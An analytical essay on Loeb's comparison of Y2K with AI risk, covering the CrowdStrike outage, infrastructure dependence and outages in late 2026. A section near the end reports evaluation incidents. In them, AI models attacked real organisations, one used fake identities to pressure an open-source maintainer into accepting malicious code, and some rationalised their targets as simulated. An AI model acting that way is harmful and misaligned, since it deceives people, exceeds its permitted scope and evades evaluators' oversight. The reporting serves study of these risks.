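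This matters because a common argument against new warnings is that the many past predictions of technological disaster were all wrong. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor lists nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming among the predicted ends of civilisation that have not arrived, before turning to AI. He accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own merits, but thinks the record should make us wary. He also writes that wealthy countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s, and that this mostly solved the problem. The forecast that pollution would make the world uninhabitable may still have been wrong, but today's clean air is poor evidence against people who said that the air would get worse unless somebody acted.

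A writer for the Manhattan Institute makes the same mistake about Y2K, crediting its prophets with a story "specific enough to be proved wrong". The quiet New Year proved North wrong but not de Jager, because de Jager's claim was about what would happen if people left their systems alone, and most large organisations had not. Even Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2006), recalls in *The misallocation of scepticism* that "we were promised" the end of the world as we know it, although he mainly objects to the cost of the repairs.

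The opposite mistake is to call every disaster that fails to happen an averted one. Anyone could then defend any warning as correct if disaster came and as effective if it didn't. Some of the prophets claimed no credit for prevention and instead maintained that the danger had not passed. WORLD's *'Feeling a little let down'* reports that Hyatt told his followers in January 2000 that things were "far from over", and that North was still worried about supply chains on 3 January.

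We need evidence about unrepaired systems to tell an averted disaster from a false prediction. Engineers can test such systems before the date, as they did at Chrysler and Kraft, or researchers can look at places that did little, such as Italy. The severity of the faults matters as well as their number. A consultancy quoted in Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2 per cent could give "non-compliant results", which ranged from failing to run to making the occasional mistake. An older article quoted by KQED reported a poll in which 44 per cent of American companies had already had Y2K failures. The fault was therefore common, but companies could evidently survive many of its effects.

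We can also judge warnings by whether the people giving them had a mechanism in mind and changed their forecasts when the evidence changed. The officials who feared power cuts in 1998 expected much less trouble by late 1999, while North barely changed his forecast even after the date had passed. By these standards, Y2K included both a real danger to payrolls and banking, which was averted, and a false prediction that planes would fall. That prediction was false because aircraft chips mostly did not use the calendar and would have been safe without repairs.

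### Dependence on unseen computers

Loeb most wants people to remember their dependence on computers. He says Y2K made people recognise "that computer systems were holding up the sky". He cites his own "Apocalypse When", from the first issue of the magazine Empty Set (2025), for the related view that Y2K lets us ask what risks societies surround themselves with once they embrace computers.

Loeb's favourite witness is Kevin Schick, research director at Gartner, who testified at Congress's first Y2K hearing in 1996. "We use computers for everything", Schick said, meaning the systems behind essential services as well as those of individual companies. Fewer homes had a computer then than now, but computers already helped to supply homes with electricity. Congress later held hearings on nuclear reactors, oil imports and whether McDonald's was ready. Gartner sold advice on Y2K, and gihyo.jp's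 *Pacific Connection* quotes Schick saying in 1997 that the alternative to dealing with the problem was "going out of business". But his point about dependence on computers does not rely on his forecasts being right.

Preparing for Y2K also exposed weaknesses that had nothing to do with dates. Jeff Fishburn, who worked on Y2K planning for a hospital group in Oregon, described a rehearsal in which one hospital switched to its emergency generators. Ten minutes later, the administrator learned that the new MRI scanners weren't correctly connected to the backup supply. Staff had about 15 minutes to restore the main power to prevent serious damage to the magnets. Without the rehearsal, the hospital might have discovered the problem during a real power cut.

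### The CrowdStrike outage

Loeb's example of the harm caused by forgetting is the outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on Windows computers. The update was a data file that used 21 input fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values, so it tried to read a 21st from memory it should not have accessed. An ordinary program would probably have closed, but part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. Many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

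CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. They included machines at airlines, banks and emergency services, so the effects were far out of proportion to their number. Technicians often had to restart each computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Within a week CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of its Windows installations were working again.

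Loeb writes that the CrowdStrike outage seemed to be "a replay of the failures anticipated" for 2000. He grants that there were "key differences" but does not name them, and they affect the lesson. Everyone knew the date of Y2K years in advance, but no airline could have searched its computers in June 2024 for a fault in a file that CrowdStrike had not yet sent. Loeb quotes Schick's advice that it is much cheaper to resolve a problem before something breaks, but only CrowdStrike could have followed it, by testing the file properly or sending it to a few customers first. Other companies could have limited the damage by relying less on one supplier or by practising recovery.

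The Y2K and CrowdStrike faults were also nearly opposite. In his December 2024 essay, Loeb argues that the real risk of computing is our reliance on "poorly maintained lines of code". This describes Y2K well, but CrowdStrike's customers were in trouble because their security software promptly installed a faulty update. Computers that were switched off during the 78 minutes when the update was being distributed were unaffected.

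Every computer that crashed in July 2024 had the same fault and needed the same fix. Bellovin says of Y2K that "there was no one fix", because every program and database needed its own analysis. The quick recovery in 2024 therefore doesn't show that organisations could have waited for systems to fail before fixing Y2K problems.

Loeb's best-supported claim is that a small error can now stop many services at the same time. Thomas made the same point in the oral history, years before the outage. His example was GPS, which is easy to jam and which many otherwise separate systems use for navigation and timing.

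It is harder to show that mocking Y2K helped cause the outage. Representative Constance Morella asked in early 2000 whether Y2K would lead to better long-term planning or "just prolong the shortsighted thinking" behind it. Loeb answers that derision kept Y2K from inspiring much effort to plan better. But companies had ordinary commercial reasons to buy a popular security product, and would have had them even if everyone remembered Y2K accurately.

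People who worked on Y2K disagree about how much anyone learned. De Jager answered, "Not a bloody thing", and pointed out that credit cards still show two-digit years. This is weak evidence, because a card expires within a few years and nobody is likely to mistake the century. Ingevaldson thought executives had finally understood how critical their computer systems were. England said organisations cleared up a lot of "technical debt", the extra work that builds up when programmers take shortcuts and leave them in place. He also said, "We learned many things not to do, but we still do them." If so, remembering Y2K correctly would not be enough to prevent the same mistakes, because some of the people who remembered it best went on making them.

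## What Loeb draws from Y2K about AI

Loeb applied his history to artificial intelligence in May 2026, in *New Initials, Old Issues*. He concedes early on that the history of Y2K cannot settle whether AI will destroy the world. He thinks it can still show people what to look for as AI spreads into ordinary life, and his argument has four steps:

1. Dramatic scenarios dominate discussion of AI and may distract people from duller but serious dangers.
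2. Y2K was dangerous because programmers had adopted a convention that saved money, and because computers then became part of critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, banking and telecommunications, whose failure would disrupt a whole society).
3. Organisations are now building AI into the same infrastructure, again for the sake of efficiency and savings.
4. People should therefore pay attention to the technical standards they are adopting and to their growing dependence on AI.

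In the dramatic scenarios Loeb lists, AI wipes out humanity, creates an inescapable surveillance state, or drains life of meaning through layoffs and machine-made content. He calls all of these "existential risks", though most writers use the term more narrowly, for the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects.

### PDD-63 and dependence on infrastructure

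Loeb supports his point about infrastructure mainly with Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which President Clinton issued in May 1998. It came out of a commission Clinton had set up in 1996 to study threats to critical infrastructure. In 1997 the commission described Y2K as a "well-publicized example" of the vulnerability that comes with dependence on computers. The directive, as Loeb quotes it, warned that computer systems were creating "new vulnerabilities" as they became "increasingly automated and interlinked".

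Officials treated Y2K as one case of a wider problem, the country's dependence on computers. Fixing every date would not have reduced that dependence. Loeb writes that computers had become "critical infrastructure and critical to infrastructure".

This is also why Loeb thinks refusing to use AI offers limited protection. People who never touched a computer in 1999 still relied on them for electricity and banking. He suggests that people who swear off AI may likewise be coming to depend on it and on the choices its builders make.

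Loeb is probably right, but his evidence is thin. He cites an article from MIT's business school on the use of AI in banks, and mentions telecommunications, oil and gas without giving a source. He is also quick to infer dependence from use. Without AI, a bank could go back to writing its own letters faster than it could rehire fraud investigators it had dismissed. An organisation could find out how dependent it is by switching the AI off for a day, much as the Oregon hospital discovered that its scanners were badly connected by running on its generator.

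Loeb develops the part about standards even less. He asks which innocuous standards of today might cause trouble in thirty years, but he does not name a candidate. He may have in mind something like this hypothetical case. Suppose hospitals agree on a short format in which AI systems exchange summaries of patients' records, and to save space they leave out how confident the system was about each entry. The format might work well for years, until other software starts treating guesses as diagnoses. By then thousands of programs would depend on the short format, and restoring the missing information would be as tedious as restoring the century to dates was for Y2K.

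### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

Loeb raises distraction only as a question. The editors of *Nature* were blunter in 2023, when they told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticizes them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

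The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in a larger experiment about three weeks later. The correction was necessary because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of them would look significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if there were no real effects.

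Participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. To show that dramatic scenarios dominate, Loeb mainly points to technology executives and financiers who keep talking about them. He may be right about the executives, but the public seems to have had other worries in 2024, when these experiments took place.

The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect readers, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend that afternoon on the power grid. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions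 whether talk of existential risk fed the hype and investment that crowd out attention to present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the talk.

The experiments also don't match Loeb's question. The present harms that concerned participants most included bias, misinformation and job losses. Loeb counts layoffs among the dramatic scenarios, and he thinks people neglect the dangers of standards and dependence. Both kinds of headline could easily draw attention away from those dangers.

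Loeb's own history of Y2K weakens his point here. Congress held dozens of hearings on subjects like payment systems and electricity during the years when Y2K coverage was most lurid. It is hard to see any sign that fear of a catastrophe distracted officials from dull infrastructure in 1998.

### How far AI resembles Y2K

In *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, a blog post from the same month as Loeb's essay, Bryan (2026) sets out the obvious differences. Y2K had a deadline and a known fix. It was a bug nobody wanted, whereas millions of people are trying to make AI more powerful.

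Many people wanted the two-digit year in the 1960s because it saved space and money, though nobody wanted it by 1999. Loeb says that organisations are adopting AI for the same reasons they adopted the two-digit year, and that those reasons gave people little cause to think about the long run. His comparison is strongest here because he does not claim that AI is a fault, as the two-digit year turned out to be.

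A bigger difference is that Y2K had a deadline. De Jager's boss could leave the problem to somebody else in 1978, but by 1998 managers knew how many weeks they had left. Society has no deadline for deciding how far to rely on AI, so everyone can keep leaving the decision to somebody else.

People also agreed more about what it meant to fix Y2K than they do about what it would mean to fix AI. Y2K had no single patch, but everyone knew that a repaired program should get the date right.

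These differences weaken the reassuring half of the analogy more than the worrying half. Loeb quotes Clinton's hope, in a July 1998 speech, that Y2K would be "the first challenge of the twenty-first century successfully met", and adds that it was. But that success owed a lot to the deadline and to a clear test of when the work was done. The worrying claim, that people are coming to depend on systems they cannot see, doesn't rely on either.

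In late 2023, the columnist Peggy Noonan drew a far more alarmed lesson in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*. She passed on an acquaintance's theory that the century so far has been "a reverse Y2K". According to this theory, computers kept working past midnight but then slowly damaged children, culture and politics, and few people worried because 2000 had turned out all right. She thought people were accepting AI just as passively, and wanted them to treat it "as if this is Y2K, only real".

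The last two words reflect the memory of Y2K that Loeb objects to, and they are odd from someone who has just granted that remedies "may have saved the day". Her argument would be stronger without them. If Y2K was a real problem, it is an example of people taking a warning seriously and acting in time, which is what she wants them to do about AI. She and Loeb agree that society has grown dependent on computers without paying enough attention. But she mainly fears that AI will escape control and that the people building it are unfit to hold so much power, and Y2K has little bearing on either.

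Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, which the Social Science Research Council published three months before Loeb's essay, takes the opposite view. Thelot fits warnings about superintelligent AI to the pattern of religious prophecy, in which a corrupt world passes through tribulation to utopia, and infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. Y2K is a good counterexample. Gary North told a very similar story about it, but payroll software still couldn't correctly subtract dates across the turn of the century. Because a warning can resemble religious prophecy and still concern a real defect, someone has to check for the defect.

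Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the bug was real but says that fear set off a spending frenzy and that corporations are now repeating it with AI. Quiggin's point that managers risked little by overspending gives the claim about Y2K some support. It does not show that people are overspending on AI out of fear, and most of the money going into AI comes from people who hope to profit.

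Loeb does not dismiss the possibility of catastrophe as Thelot does, but his advice goes slightly further than his evidence. He recommends looking at the everyday uses of AI "instead of focusing on End of Days scenarios". If we cannot learn from Y2K whether AI will end the world, we cannot use it to decide how much attention that possibility deserves. Y2K does give us a reason to study infrastructure, but Loeb only needed to recommend doing so in addition to studying catastrophic scenarios.

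### Murderous robots and poorly maintained code

In a December 2024 essay on the comedy film *Y2K*, in which the bug sets off a robot uprising, Loeb wrote that computing's real risks "have less to do with murderous robots" than with reliance on badly maintained code. He did not rule out harmful behaviour by machines, but events in 2026 make his comparison look less convincing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times that July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in ten of those runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused,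 and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results do not show how often a publicly available model would do this. The task may also have encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules, though the model also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake.

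AISI could not at first say whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reported that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Thinking it was only in a test therefore does not excuse all of its attacks.

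Other developers' tests had already gone wrong in related ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without access to the internet, but a misconfiguration left them connected to it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the company's own models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

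None of these models was murderous. They seem to have been trying to complete a task, not to hurt anyone, and the incidents don't show that AI is likely to cause human extinction. But "poorly maintained lines of code" is a bad description of a model that invents people to deceive a programmer. Loeb's contrast leaves out software that does harm by pursuing a goal competently.

Testing, the best tool the Y2K repairers had, is also less reliable for this kind of software. Engineers learned what a system would do in 2000 by setting its clock forward, and the system could not detect that the date was false. An AI model can reason about whether its surroundings are real, as Mythos 5 did, so its behaviour in a test may not show how it will behave elsewhere.

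The incidents support Loeb's argument in one respect. Ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong instruction or an unnoticed internet connection, contributed to several of them. In the worst case, the target was open-source code, which other programs may rely on without their users knowing, and a careful maintainer stopped the attack. People worried about harmful AI therefore have good reason to care about how well such software is maintained.

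### The outages of November 2026

A run of technical failures in November 2026, six months after Loeb's essay, supports his worry about infrastructure more directly. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the explanations for these failures.

| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix; the company said AI did not cause it |
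| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Maintenance; the director of national intelligence blamed security patches |

The aviation failure stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds this more frightening than an attack would have been, an idea familiar to Loeb's readers. Passengers stranded at airports that day could not opt out of the aviation agency's network.

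Only the last case in the table has a reported connection with AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites, and organisations rushed to install patches before attackers could exploit the flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching, and that this had happened at the National Security Agency. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance".

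If Clayton is right, AI contributed to the failure by finding faults in ordinary software faster than people could safely repair them, even though it ran nothing inside the agency's network. Loeb describes a slightly different danger, in which AI becomes part of the infrastructure and then fails there. AI's fault-finding may be a more immediate danger, because it affects every organisation with old code, including any that refuses to use AI.

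It also resembles Y2K in a way Loeb does not mention, because the repairs can themselves cause failures. A botched Y2K repair left the Pentagon without satellite intelligence, even though the repairers had years of notice. An organisation with a newly discovered flaw must weigh each extra day of testing against the risk that attackers get in first. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at creating patches for them. As long as that remains true, rushed repairs and the outages they cause are likely to become more common.

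### Bemer's "Human Protection Agency"

Loeb ends with a suggestion from Bemer, the programmer who had warned in 1971 about two-digit years. In a 1974 article, "Computers and Our Society", Bemer wrote that people were "at the mercy of a system that must be fully operational". He wondered whether the United States might one day add a "Human Protection Agency" to its Environmental Protection Agency. Loeb comments that "perhaps that day is coming soon."

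He does not say what the agency would do or what powers it would have. The history of Y2K suggests at least that it should be permanent. Koskinen's council and the Senate committee were temporary, which made sense for a problem with a fixed date, but dependence on AI will not end on a set date.

AISI already tests what models can do. To address Loeb's concerns, somebody would also need to examine the organisations that use them and find out which banks, hospitals and utilities could keep working without AI, and how many rely on the same supplier. The CrowdStrike outage showed how much relying on the same supplier can matter. An agency could start looking into this reliance now, without first settling whether AI might end the world.
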